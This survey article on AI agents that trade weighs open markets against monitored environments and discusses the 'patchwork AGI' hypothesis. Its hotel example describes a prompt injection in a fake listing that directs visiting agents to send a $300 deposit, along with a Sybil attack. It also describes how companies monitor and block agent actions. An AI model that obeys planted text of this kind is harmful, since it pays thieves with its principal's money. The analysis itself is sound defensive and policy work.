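# Open markets or controlled environments for AI agents that trade

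## What it means for AI agents to trade in open or controlled settings

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks for a person or organisation with little step-by-step direction. Some can now spend money. In November 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for a user's shopping, to a limited group of American subscribers. Nine days earlier Google had begun to offer purchases inside its Gemini app in Canada, according to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). Sellers are using agents too, and in small trials agents have haggled with each other over real goods. The economists and AI researchers who study such markets disagree about how open they should be, and to whom.

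### Agents, principals and transactions

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can plan, act and react to results on someone's behalf. A conventional program sends the model a request, and the model responds with an action, such as a search or a click. The program carries out the action and returns the result as text, and the model then chooses its next action. The person or organisation the agent acts for is called its principal, a term from economics.

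Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, illustrate developers' ambition with an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. They also explain that a principal cannot count on getting what he wants, because nobody can write a contract that covers every case or spell out his preferences over every possible purchase, so the agent has to fill the gaps. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial market for the company's staff, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

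This loop is vulnerable because the principal's instructions and the web page being inspected both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to tell them apart. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker might use a hotel listing to tell any visiting agent to pay a deposit into a particular account.

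An agent that trades takes over some or all of the steps of a deal: finding a seller, asking questions, agreeing a price and paying. Principals are far more willing to hand over the early steps than the last. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, from the payments-news outlet PYMNTS, reports that more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, while 6% would let one buy on its own. An Okta survey reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) found that 31% would be likely to allow a purchase without review. The surveys worded the question differently, which may account for some of the gap, but on either figure most people still want to review a purchase first. ChatGPT Wallet lets them do so by having the user check the goods, the amount and the card, then confirm each purchase, for instance with a fingerprint. In Anthropic's trial,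 by contrast, the agents never consulted their principals once trading had begun.

### Agents on one side, or on both

Most shopping agents today use online shops designed for people. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an agent imitates a human user by clicking through the pages. It can ask only what the web form lets it ask. If a caterer takes unusual orders through a basic contact form and a follow-up call, the agent can use only the form. This method can also put the agent in conflict with the shop, because a shop that sells advertising wants people to look at its pages. Amazon, which took in $20 billion from advertising services in the third quarter of 2026, has blocked Meta's Muse agent from its retail site, Digiday reports. Amazon may want to protect that income, though other motives are also plausible.

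In a two-sided agent market, a buyer's assistant agent deals directly with a seller's service agent. The assistant has information about the buyer's preferences and circumstances, and the service agent can answer questions and make offers. Rothschild and colleagues describe a woman who would like a new tax preparer but dreads explaining her finances again. Her assistant already has the details and could share them with any number of preparers' service agents. Amazon's Rufus, a chat assistant inside the company's own shop, is not yet a service agent in this sense because other agents have no way to communicate with it.

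Two open standards provide much of the technical infrastructure. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a calendar, a database or a search engine. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) explains that Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different companies find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results, starting from an "agent card" on which each agent's owner describes what it can do and how to reach it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counts the organisations that support A2A, which is a poor guide to how many deals pass through it. A companion protocol handles payment authorisation.

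Neither standard makes a market open. Rothschild and colleagues distinguish unscripted communication, in which agents can discuss anything without a fixed format, from unrestricted communication, in which they can discuss it with anyone. Engineers can make unscripted communication possible, but unrestricted communication depends on who runs the market and on what terms. Walmart, for example, has announced a gateway for outside agents that uses MCP, an open standard, but the company still decides which agents can use the gateway. It has also announced a rulebook and intends to block agents that break the rules.

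### Origin and permeability

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another. In computing, a sandbox is usually a sealed test area, but a sandbox economy may not be sealed at all. They classify these economies by origin and permeability. The origin is intentional if someone builds the market for a purpose, and emergent if the market grows out of many separate decisions to adopt the technology. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the agent market can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

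Today's shopping agents come closest to an economy that is both emergent and permeable. It is emergent because OpenAI, Google, Walmart and Amazon each made their own decisions without an overall plan, and permeable because the agents spend real money on real goods. Most of these agents still deal with ordinary websites, so this is at most the beginning of a sandbox economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect it to grow by default, and they acknowledge that a fully permeable economy that arose by accident would amount to AI agents taking part in the human economy.

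Project Deal was intentional and permeable. In December 2025 Anthropic set up a classified-ads market on its office messaging system for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Its Claude models bargained for both buyers and sellers. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and swapped them.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a research simulation, is an example of an intentional and nearly impermeable market. In its experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents over restaurant meals and home improvements. These goods and services existed only as synthetic data, and a central transaction layer handled simulated payments, so only the researchers' findings left the market.

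An economy that is emergent and impermeable is harder to find. Tomašev and colleagues suggest only that some separation might arise by itself if people and AI agents had practical difficulty trading with each other. One can imagine agents from several firms paying one another for tiny data lookups in computing credits that no shop or bank accepts. Even then, the separation would be weak, because the firms would buy the computing with ordinary money.

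Permeability comes in degrees. A perfectly sealed market would be useless for commerce, so anyone who wants protection has to choose how much insulation to add, for instance by restricting payments. Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability as the collective result of many actors' decisions. A firm that insulates its own market will change little if its competitors leave theirs exposed.

### Two meanings of "open"

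"Open" can describe who may take part in a market or how far the market can affect the human economy. A market can be open in one sense but not the other. Anthropic limited its market to 69 volunteers from one office, but money and snowboards changed hands. Microsoft published its simulation as open-source code, so anyone can connect an agent of any make, but no customer in it can lose money.

In an open market, any agent may find, approach and deal with any other, and no single owner decides who takes part. A walled garden is a platform whose owner decides which agents may operate on it and whom they may deal with. Both definitions concern entry, so a walled garden may have no insulation from the wider economy. In March 2025, for example, Meta launched free service agents for business pages. They answered only people on Meta's platforms, but those people were ordinary customers of ordinary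 businesses. A controlled environment has a defined boundary, entry conditions, monitoring and a party able to intervene, so the term covers both who may enter and what effects the agents can have.

A writer can support insulating agent markets without wanting one company to pick the traders, and confusing these two kinds of control causes much misunderstanding. Tomašev and colleagues recommend automatic containment of malfunctioning agents alongside open standards to prevent walled gardens. They also contemplate laws against dealing with unregistered agents, which would limit that openness.

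### One holiday booking under four arrangements

A hotel booking example adapted from Tomašev and colleagues illustrates the differences. Anna and Ben want the same room for the same week. Anna cares most about the beach and a gym, and Ben about public transport. Their assistant agents come from rival companies, and the hotel has its own service agent. The assistants may bid against each other, or Ben's assistant may pay Anna's to give up the room, and Anna's may spend the money on another request that matters more to her. A thief has also posted a fake listing for a similar room, containing a prompt injection that tells visiting agents to send a $300 deposit at once.

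Anyone can join on the open web, including the thief. He could mount a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, by running two hundred false guests whose agents vouch for his listing. There is no market owner to stop the deal, but Ben can stop it if his assistant has to ask him first, and his card issuer might refuse the payment. If neither acts in time, the $300 comes out of Ben's account, and it is partly unsettled whether he can recover it from anyone. Tomašev and colleagues list seven places where the fault may lie, including the underlying model, the user's request and an attack by another agent, and they expect different parties to be liable in different cases. In Britain, under the guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a business is responsible for what its AI agent does just as it is for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. Anthropic's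 claim that legal frameworks for agents of this kind do not exist yet is therefore too broad, at least for sellers' agents in Britain. The real hotel would have to answer for its agent if it had misled Ben, but the guidance is little help against a thief who has vanished.

If the hotel's service agent is instead in a walled garden owned by the maker of Anna's assistant, Ben's assistant cannot enter and compete for the room unless the owner admits it. The owner can also screen out the thief, remove him later or cancel a deal in progress. If he gets in and Anna's assistant pays him, who bears the loss will depend largely on the owner's terms. Rothschild and colleagues suggest that such platforms could insure users against their agents' mistakes, but an owner might decline to. Such insurance would also not compensate Ben for losing the chance to bid if his assistant is kept out.

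In a monitored market with gated payments, both assistants can join after registering and meeting the entry conditions. The thief might also get in, but under an identity that investigators could trace. Bids and side payments use the market's own currency. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that flag suspicious activity, another automated layer that can temporarily freeze an account or transaction, and human reviewers for hard cases. The operator can therefore stop the deal, and Ben has another chance to stop it at the gate, where market currency is exchanged for ordinary money. Retail already has parts of such a gate. ChatGPT Wallet hides the real card number from both the agent and the shop, and Walmart plans to let customers cap what an agent may spend without asking, giving $50, $100 and $200 as examples. With a $100 cap, the thief's demand would need Ben's approval. If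 Ben approves it, or if the thief stays under the cap by asking for $90, someone still has to bear the loss. A tamper-proof record of the transaction would show what happened, but who pays would have to be decided under the market's rules or by a court.

In a sealed simulation, the researcher decides who joins and can safely admit everyone, including the thief with his two hundred false guests. Microsoft's team put prompt injections into its own market to see which models they would manipulate. The researcher can also stop the run at any point, change one assistant's model and start again. The simulation scores each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price he paid, so Ben's loss is only a lower score. No real holiday is bought, and the only money spent is on computing.

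### The question in dispute

People disagree about which agents should be able to enter markets that use real money, and how separate their trading should be from the rest of the economy. Advocates of open markets hold that any agent should be able to deal with any other without asking a platform owner's permission, much as any browser can reach any website. Advocates of controlled environments hold that agent markets should run inside monitored boundaries with gated links to the human economy. They see a stronger case for this if general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of them generally intelligent alone ("patchwork AGI"). Advocates of conditional access hold that a market must admit every agent that meets stated requirements and may turn away any that does not.

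## Whether advanced AI will arise as many interacting systems

Most research on AI safety assumes a single powerful system, built by one developer who can test it before release. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that another possibility deserves serious attention. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform, first appears in a network of agents with many owners. If that happens, nobody will have a single system to test before release, and the rules of the markets where those agents meet will matter for safety as well as for commerce.

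### How a patchwork would form

The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Developers add further differences when they turn models into agents, such as by giving one agent a search engine and another permission to run code. They also write scaffolding, the surrounding program that controls the order of an agent's steps and supplies knowledge of a particular field. Scaffolding that helps an agent with tax returns may hinder it on other tasks, so agents can become specialists even if they run on similar models.

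Specialists gain from passing work to each other. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial analysis report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and agent A combines the results.

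Cost is another reason to expect many systems. Using the most capable model for every job would be wasteful, and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. The authors therefore expect demand for many cheap, specialised agents. Protocols such as MCP and A2A make these agents easier to connect. With enough connections, the network as a whole might be able to do everything a person can, even though no single agent in it could. The change might be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a much better orchestrator, an agent that splits up tasks and assigns the parts. It might also happen without an orchestrator, if agents buy the skills they lack from each other.

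How soon this could happen depends partly on the cost of putting an agent to work. A high cost would keep the network sparse and the risk further off, but if common standards bring the cost close to zero, the network could become dense before anyone has built adequate safeguards.

A patchwork might have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues propose signs to watch for. The main one is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across a range of subjects wide enough to count as general. An observer could track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. The observer could also map which agents deal with each other and look for stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information ("intelligence cores"). Tomašev and colleagues do not say how wide the range of subjects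 must be, and some threshold is needed because the four agents in the financial example already do together what none can do alone, yet nobody would call them generally intelligent.

People might also be part of the network. If agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow tasks or physical work, the authors would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described a precursor of this idea, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could keep improving without any general intelligence inside it. His picture is more reassuring than the patchwork, because a service that translates a document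 has no reason to do anything after delivering the translation, whereas the agents in a patchwork may hold money, make plans and act for principals whose interests conflict.

### Whether single models will absorb the specialists' work

One piece of evidence for the hypothesis is out of date. Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models had a time horizon of less than three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026 METR, the research organisation that runs the measurements, put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The need to split up long jobs because no single agent can finish them is therefore much weaker. Uneven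 skills could still be a reason to divide work among agents, since a model that can complete software tasks that take a person two days may be poor at other work.

The financial report is a weak example for a similar reason. Agents B, C and D differ mainly in their tools, and a developer can give one agent a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter. Many commercial agents already have all three.

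Specialist training may not make much difference either. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a general Llama model with physics and chemistry specialists built on the same base, and the general model did better even on physics and chemistry questions. The paper also tested three ways of using pools drawn from 23 models: sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, taking a majority vote, and having a judge model pick the best answer. A perfect chooser would have gained from every model added to the pool, but these methods nearly always lost accuracy as the pool grew, and often did worse than the pool's best single member. Pools drawn from one family of related models held up best. A patchwork depends on sending work to the right agent, and the methods tested here failed at that step. However, the study used exam questions, so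 it could not detect an advantage from owning a private database.

The argument from cost has stronger support. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), the teams with the best accuracy for their price on five benchmarks used different models in different roles, and the best planner was typically not the best executor. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild programs from a working copy and its documentation. A team of strong agents beat a single strong agent but cost three to seven times as much. A team with a strong lead agent and cheap workers that only explored and planned achieved 47.5% of that improvement for 13.9% of the extra cost. When the cheap workers wrote the code, the team did worse than the single strong agent.

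However, the cheap workers ran on a smaller general model from the same OpenAI range as the lead, not on specialist models. Such results support dividing labour by price more than by expertise, and one company can sell models at every price.

### Groups against single agents at equal cost

Groups of agents often appear to outperform single agents, but they also tend to use more computing, which a single agent could spend on thinking for longer or making several attempts. In *ST-Bench* (2026), the best of ten multi-agent workflows scored 32.0 out of 100 on scientific data analysis, against 11.0 for a single GPT-5 agent, mostly because it reached a usable result more often.

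Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of groups of AI agents. In one, which covered 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated reached 71.5%, and a majority vote among five independent answers reached 74.7%. The vote also needed less computing because it used only the agents' answers from before the debate. Across the nine studies, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single-agent methods that took repeated samples or had a matched budget.

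There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* all the material available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that a group's members write on the basis of *C*. Information theory gives

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *C*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use this inequality to predict that a single agent will do at least as well as a group that has the same budget of "thinking tokens", the fragments of text in which a model reasons before answering. They tested four models on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and debating groups 38.0%. Debaters were ahead with 100 tokens, by 37.0% to 29.0%,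 but that was too few for either to reason usefully. The inequality also assumes that the agent makes full use of its material. Models often overlook things in long or cluttered text, and Tran and Kiela expect groups to become competitive there.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team with three fixed roles to a single agent. With the same total number of model calls, the team scored 1.5 points higher, a gap that could easily be chance. In a separate comparison that allowed the team two to three times as much computing, the two tied.

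*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers chose 12 long tasks, from speeding up graphics-chip code to formalising a mathematical proof, in which an automatic scorer could check every attempt. Agents running a 27-billion-parameter model worked for 12 hours. The researchers compared the best result from 100 separate agents with the best from ten teams of ten, whose members shared a forum. The teams won on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. On the proof, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, compared with 19.0 for the best lone agent. At equal dollar cost, teams also beat OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks.

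Their explanation is statistical. If *B* agents work in teams of *k*, the expected best score is roughly

μₖ + σₖ√(2 ln(*B*/*k*)),

where μₖ is the average score of a team of that size and σₖ is the spread. Larger teams may raise the average, but they leave fewer attempts to choose from. With one team of 100 there is a single attempt and the second term is zero. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried both. Agents copied each other's solutions, which helped small teams but made large ones settle on one approach too early. Putting a manager in charge made matters worse: on three tasks the managed teams did worse than agents working separately, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

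These results are compatible with the inequality. In an exam-style test, every agent reads the same question and has no new facts to report. Wang and colleagues' agents ran their own experiments, so after an hour they knew different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that communication can add information only if agents hold different evidence. Even then it may not help, since agents also have to disclose the evidence and interpret it correctly. In a test that gave each debater a different part of the evidence, the debaters scored worse than random guessing among the four options.

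Agents that trade usually have different evidence. The hotel's agent has the list of free rooms and the lowest price it will accept, while Ben's assistant has his budget. Ben's assistant could not work out whether a room is vacant just by reasoning for longer. This is a good reason to expect agents with different owners to keep dealing with each other, but it is not evidence that they will become generally intelligent together.

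The winning teams do not settle that question either, because their members all ran the same model and did well by sharing discoveries, not by combining the complementary skills that the patchwork hypothesis relies on. Earlier tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, are also evidence against a very large patchwork. With up to nine agents, communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents. Mixed teams under a central coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Splitting agents into small parallel teams avoids some of this overhead, provided someone can tell which team did best, but most commercial work has no automatic scorer.

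### Firms or markets

Even if groups of agents become very capable, they need not trade, because one company can own them all and tell them what to do. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. Someone has to discover the prices, then negotiate and make a contract for each exchange. An employer avoids much of this by hiring people and directing their work. Management has costs too, and they rise as a firm grows. Firms therefore expand until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside.

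AI agents could reduce both kinds of cost. An agent that can compare a thousand suppliers and draft a contract in seconds makes it easier to buy from outside. But Hadfield and Koh point out that human nature accounts for much of the limit on the size of firms. People communicate slowly, know things they cannot put into words and mostly dislike work. A firm's agents can exchange information almost instantly, and the firm can use data from each agent to improve all the others. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating across many industries. These firms need not employ many people. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for AI development, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), companies of 100 people do the work of 100,000.

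In August 2026, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). The company screens every action before an agent carries it out. It screened more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 a week reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026).

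The figure of 30,000 does not measure how much the agents work together, and many may be on unrelated jobs. Anthropic is also an unusual firm because it makes the model its agents run on. But its monitoring illustrates an advantage of command that Coase's theory would suggest. A company can inspect everything its own agents do, whereas a customer who hires another firm's agent usually sees only the result. When flaws are hard to detect in the result, as they can be in software, keeping the job inside the firm is often cheaper than checking a supplier.

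Firms will still have to trade for things they cannot copy, such as a hotel room or another company's private records. They will also trade where interests conflict. Anna would be foolish to let the hotel run the agent that bargains for her. The most plausible outcome is therefore large groups of agents that firms command internally, with markets between the firms and their customers. However, Hadfield and Koh point out that agents are opaque and may pursue the wrong goals, so a firm may find them harder to control than employees, which would limit how far it could expand.

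### Consequences for market rules

If general intelligence emerges among agents with many owners, testing each agent before it enters a market will not be enough, because every agent could pass while the network became dangerous. Someone would have to monitor the whole network, but on the open web each party sees only its own deals. A market operator with records of all transactions could look for the signs that Tomašev and colleagues describe and slow trading if necessary. This is the strongest reason to prefer a controlled environment, and Tomašev and colleagues build their proposed safeguards around one.

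By their own account, high connection costs delay a patchwork. A market with trustworthy identities and reliable payments would reduce those costs, so it might also speed up the development its operator was supposed to watch for. Whether the better view of the network is worth the faster growth depends on how reliably the operator could recognise a patchwork in time, and the proposed signs are still vague.

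The evidence so far suggests that the hypothesis is probably partly true. Groups of agents can do better than their members on long tasks with checkable results, but the clearest successes involve copies of one model under one owner. If advanced capabilities emerge that way inside companies, market rules will not cover most of the activity. Anthropic's platform resembles a controlled environment in that its agents are monitored and someone can intervene, but those agents are doing the company's own research. A market operator could ask the company to identify any agent it sends out to buy something, but would learn little about what the other 29,999 were doing. To find out, governments would need access to the company itself. Hadfield and Koh note that regulators can assess a car by testing the finished product, while assessing an advanced model also requires information about its data and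 training that firms now keep secret. Regulators would probably also need records of what a firm's agents do together.

The hypothesis might also be false, and a single model might become generally intelligent first. There would then be little reason to monitor a market for signs of collective intelligence, but many other rules would still be useful. Anna, Ben and the hotel would still want different things, even if the same model ran all three of their agents. The thief could still post his fake listing and disappear with the $300, so the market would still need ways to establish who is behind an agent, stop a suspicious payment and decide who bears the loss. Tomašev and colleagues accept that individual AGI-level systems might also need such governance if they deal with each other.

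Some concerns would become more serious. Copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time, as Hadfield and Koh warn, so errors that would otherwise cancel out could add up. The model's owner would also have great power over trade. If the owner also ran a marketplace, it could decide both who got a capable agent and whom that agent could deal with.

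## The case for open markets

Advocates of open markets want to keep any one company from controlling both the agents and the marketplace, and they also expect openness to make trade work better. Rothschild and colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, start from the effort of explaining one's needs to each new business, as in their example of the woman who wanted a new tax preparer. Online forms and voicemail menus often shift that work onto the customer. If an assistant does it instead, she can approach one more business with almost no effort, and a firm she has never heard of can win her over with a better offer.

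The gain depends on how many businesses the assistant can reach. If 1,000 assistants and 1,000 service agents can all deal with each other, a million pairings are possible. If four companies divided them equally into separate walled gardens, each assistant could reach only 250 service agents, and 250,000 pairings would remain. A business could avoid this by joining all four gardens, but it would have to meet four sets of terms and probably pay four fees.

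### What closed platforms would keep

Platforms such as Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable bring buyers and sellers together by making both sides use a standard format. In return, they choose how to rank the sellers, and they charge referral fees. Rothschild and colleagues argue that agents that can discuss anything could find each other and agree terms without the format, so the platforms would lose much of their power. Intermediaries could still provide services such as trip insurance and dispute resolution in travel. But customers could easily switch between them, so intermediaries would have to compete harder and accept lower profits. In a walled garden, a customer who leaves also loses access to the businesses inside, which lets the owner keep more of the saving.

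Rothschild and colleagues also predict new products. For example, an assistant that tracks which news stories a reader has already read could request only the new facts from a newspaper's agent and pay a tiny sum for them. They expect such small payments in both open markets and controlled environments, but more inventive products in open markets, where an assistant can combine material from any supplier.

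Advertising would change because an assistant can consider far more offers than a person has time for. Businesses would have less reason to pay for attention and more reason to pay for honest feedback, perhaps by giving early customers a discount. The authors call this a shift from an "attention economy" to a "preference economy". They concede that paid rankings would very likely survive in a walled garden, or in an open market if most agents relied on one directory to find each other.

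### The comparison with the web

Rothschild and colleagues compare assistants to web browsers and service agents to websites. A new website doesn't need a browser company's approval, because browsers and sites follow the same published standards. A "web of agents" would work the same way, but companies and governments would first have to agree on the standards and on ways for agents to find and trust each other.

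The market could become closed even if no one bans open competition. A firm with many users could give away an assistant that deals only with service agents on the firm's own marketplace. Businesses would join to reach those users, who would then have more reason to stay. The firm could then raise its charges, as the owner of an app store can. The paper names Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta as well placed to do this, and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could build marketplaces of their own. In Microsoft's *Opening digital markets so AI can shop — and negotiate — for you*, Rothschild warns that "momentum and ease" will otherwise lead to walled gardens.

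The history of the web is less encouraging than the comparison suggests. Rothschild and colleagues recall that online commerce was becoming more decentralised around the end of the 1990s, and that the dominance of today's platforms was far from obvious. They take this as a reason to make the right choices early. But the web's technical standards stayed open throughout, and a few companies came to dominate it anyway, partly because people needed help finding sellers and knowing which to trust. An open market for agents could also end up dominated by a few companies if one company ran the directory everybody used.

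Microsoft also describes a neutral marketplace that businesses and governments would create together, like the International Space Station. The station is an odd model for an open market because its partners decide who goes aboard.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument. It offers an assistant, Copilot, but owns neither the leading online shop nor a major phone operating system, so it would benefit if the companies that own these had to admit outside agents. But the paper also lists Copilot among the assistants that could become the center of a walled garden, so it isn't simply advocacy for Microsoft.

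### Where lower transaction costs help

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give a fuller account of the savings and are more doubtful about the result. (The paper discloses that one of its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.) They expect agents to cut the transaction costs that Coase described, including the cost of checking that the other side keeps to a contract. Agents could also make it worthwhile to do some things that people now never attempt, such as asking fifty plumbers for a quote.

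The largest gains should come where one side has much more experience than the other. A family may buy a house once a decade from a seller whose estate agent does deals every week. An assistant that had learned from many purchases could reduce that disadvantage. It could also bargain for longer, because it uses only computing time. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. Such assistants could also undermine business models that depend on customers' mistakes, such as selling phone contracts to people who misjudge how much they will use their phones.

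The case for open markets depends partly on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which works for the user across many sites, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. The borrowed agent costs nothing to set up and can draw on the platform's own data, but it may steer the customer towards whatever the platform prefers to sell and ignore better offers elsewhere. The user's own agent is more likely to act in the user's interest, although a platform can slow it down or give it poorer information. This difference supports openness more directly than savings in transaction costs do, because borrowed agents can also reduce the cost of searching and haggling.

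Some of the savings disappear once everyone has an agent. When applying for a job takes no effort, each applicant has good reason to apply for every job. If 1,000 people each apply for 500 jobs instead of ten, employers receive 500,000 applications instead of 10,000 for the same number of jobs. A careful letter also no longer shows that the applicant especially wants the job. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by charging for actions that used to be free. The internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge agents that crawl their pages. An employer could set its own fee on the open web, but unlike a platform, it can't limit how many applications each person makes in total.

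Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. A hotel might advertise a low rate and reveal its cleaning charge only after a long exchange of questions. Agents are better than people at reading small print, so Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to develop more sophisticated tricks. Even honest sellers may be able to charge more. If Anna's assistant finds the one hotel with both the beach and the gym she wants, she has less reason to choose a cheaper one, and the hotel can raise its price. Many economists predicted that the internet would make prices for the same goods converge, but they largely did not converge. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question.

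Agents might also make better market designs practical. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a matching method called deferred acceptance. Each job seeker applies to her first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has places for and rejects the rest. Those rejected apply to their next choice, and employers may drop an applicant they kept earlier for a better one. When no applications are left to make, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. The method needs long, complete rankings, which people find tedious to produce but an agent could draw up from a conversation. It also needs someone to run the matching and a large group of employers who agree to accept the results. This benefit of easier communication may therefore be easier to get from an organised market than from many separate deals.

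### Prices and dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945) made an older argument for markets in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He observed that if someone had all the relevant information about resources and preferences, finding the best use of those resources would be purely a problem of logic. But this information is scattered among millions of people, and he argued that prices let them act on it without collecting it in one place. If a music festival fills the town, the hotel raises the price of its last room. Ben's assistant only needs to know that the room now costs more than Ben thinks it is worth, even if it knows nothing about the festival. Ben then goes elsewhere, which leaves the room for someone who values it more.

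Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, applied this reasoning to software. Programmers had traditionally written one fixed rule for sharing out a computer's memory and processing time. Miller and Drexler thought this central planning would fail as machines became more varied and connected, because thousands of programmers each knew something about which tasks mattered. They proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs would buy computing from its owners and pass the cost on to whoever used their services. A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), proposed an auction in which a waiting program's bid could rise automatically until the program won processing time. A program that wanted to stay in memory would pay rent, and the system would evict it if nobody valued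 it enough to cover the rent.

Following Coase, they expected small programs to group themselves into "firms" rather than trade over everything, because haggling over a trivial calculation would take more effort than it was worth. They predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". They also answered the objection that programs were too simple to trade, citing laboratory auctions in which people could only make and accept bids and knew nothing about each other's preferences. These people quickly reached the prices that are best according to economic theory, and simple programs had done about as well. Miller later co-founded Agoric, a blockchain company that hosts the papers on its website.

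A platform with better AI could learn a great deal about everyone by observing every purchase, but Hayek's argument would still apply because people have reasons to hide what they know. If Ben's assistant revealed that he would pay $200 for a $150 room, the hotel could charge him $200. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold such information strategically, and giving the platform more computing power would not make them reveal it.

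However, the argument works better against central planning than against walled gardens, which also have prices. Amazon, for example, does not decide how many kettles the country needs. A walled garden still loses information from those it excludes. If Ben's assistant cannot bid for the room, the price does not reflect what he would have paid. This loss may be small where a garden already has many buyers and sellers.

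### A result about traffic

Competition can sometimes help firms coordinate. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, consider self-driving cars that make the same journey every day by one of two roads. Suppose the upper road always takes an hour, and the lower road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of cars that use it. The average journey in hours is

(1 − *x*) · 1 + *x* · *x*,

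which is lowest when half the cars take each road. It is then three-quarters of an hour. But a passenger sent by the upper road could save half an hour by overriding the car and taking the lower one. If everyone did this, the lower road would take an hour as well.

Now suppose that several companies plan the routes, each trying to minimise its own customers' total travel time. They split the traffic evenly between the two roads and rotate the customers, so that everyone averages three-quarters of an hour. If customers disobey, the companies retaliate by planning selfishly for a while, which puts a larger share *F* of the cars on the lower road. A customer who always takes that road then needs at least *F* hours, so the threat deters disobedience only if *F* is more than three-quarters.

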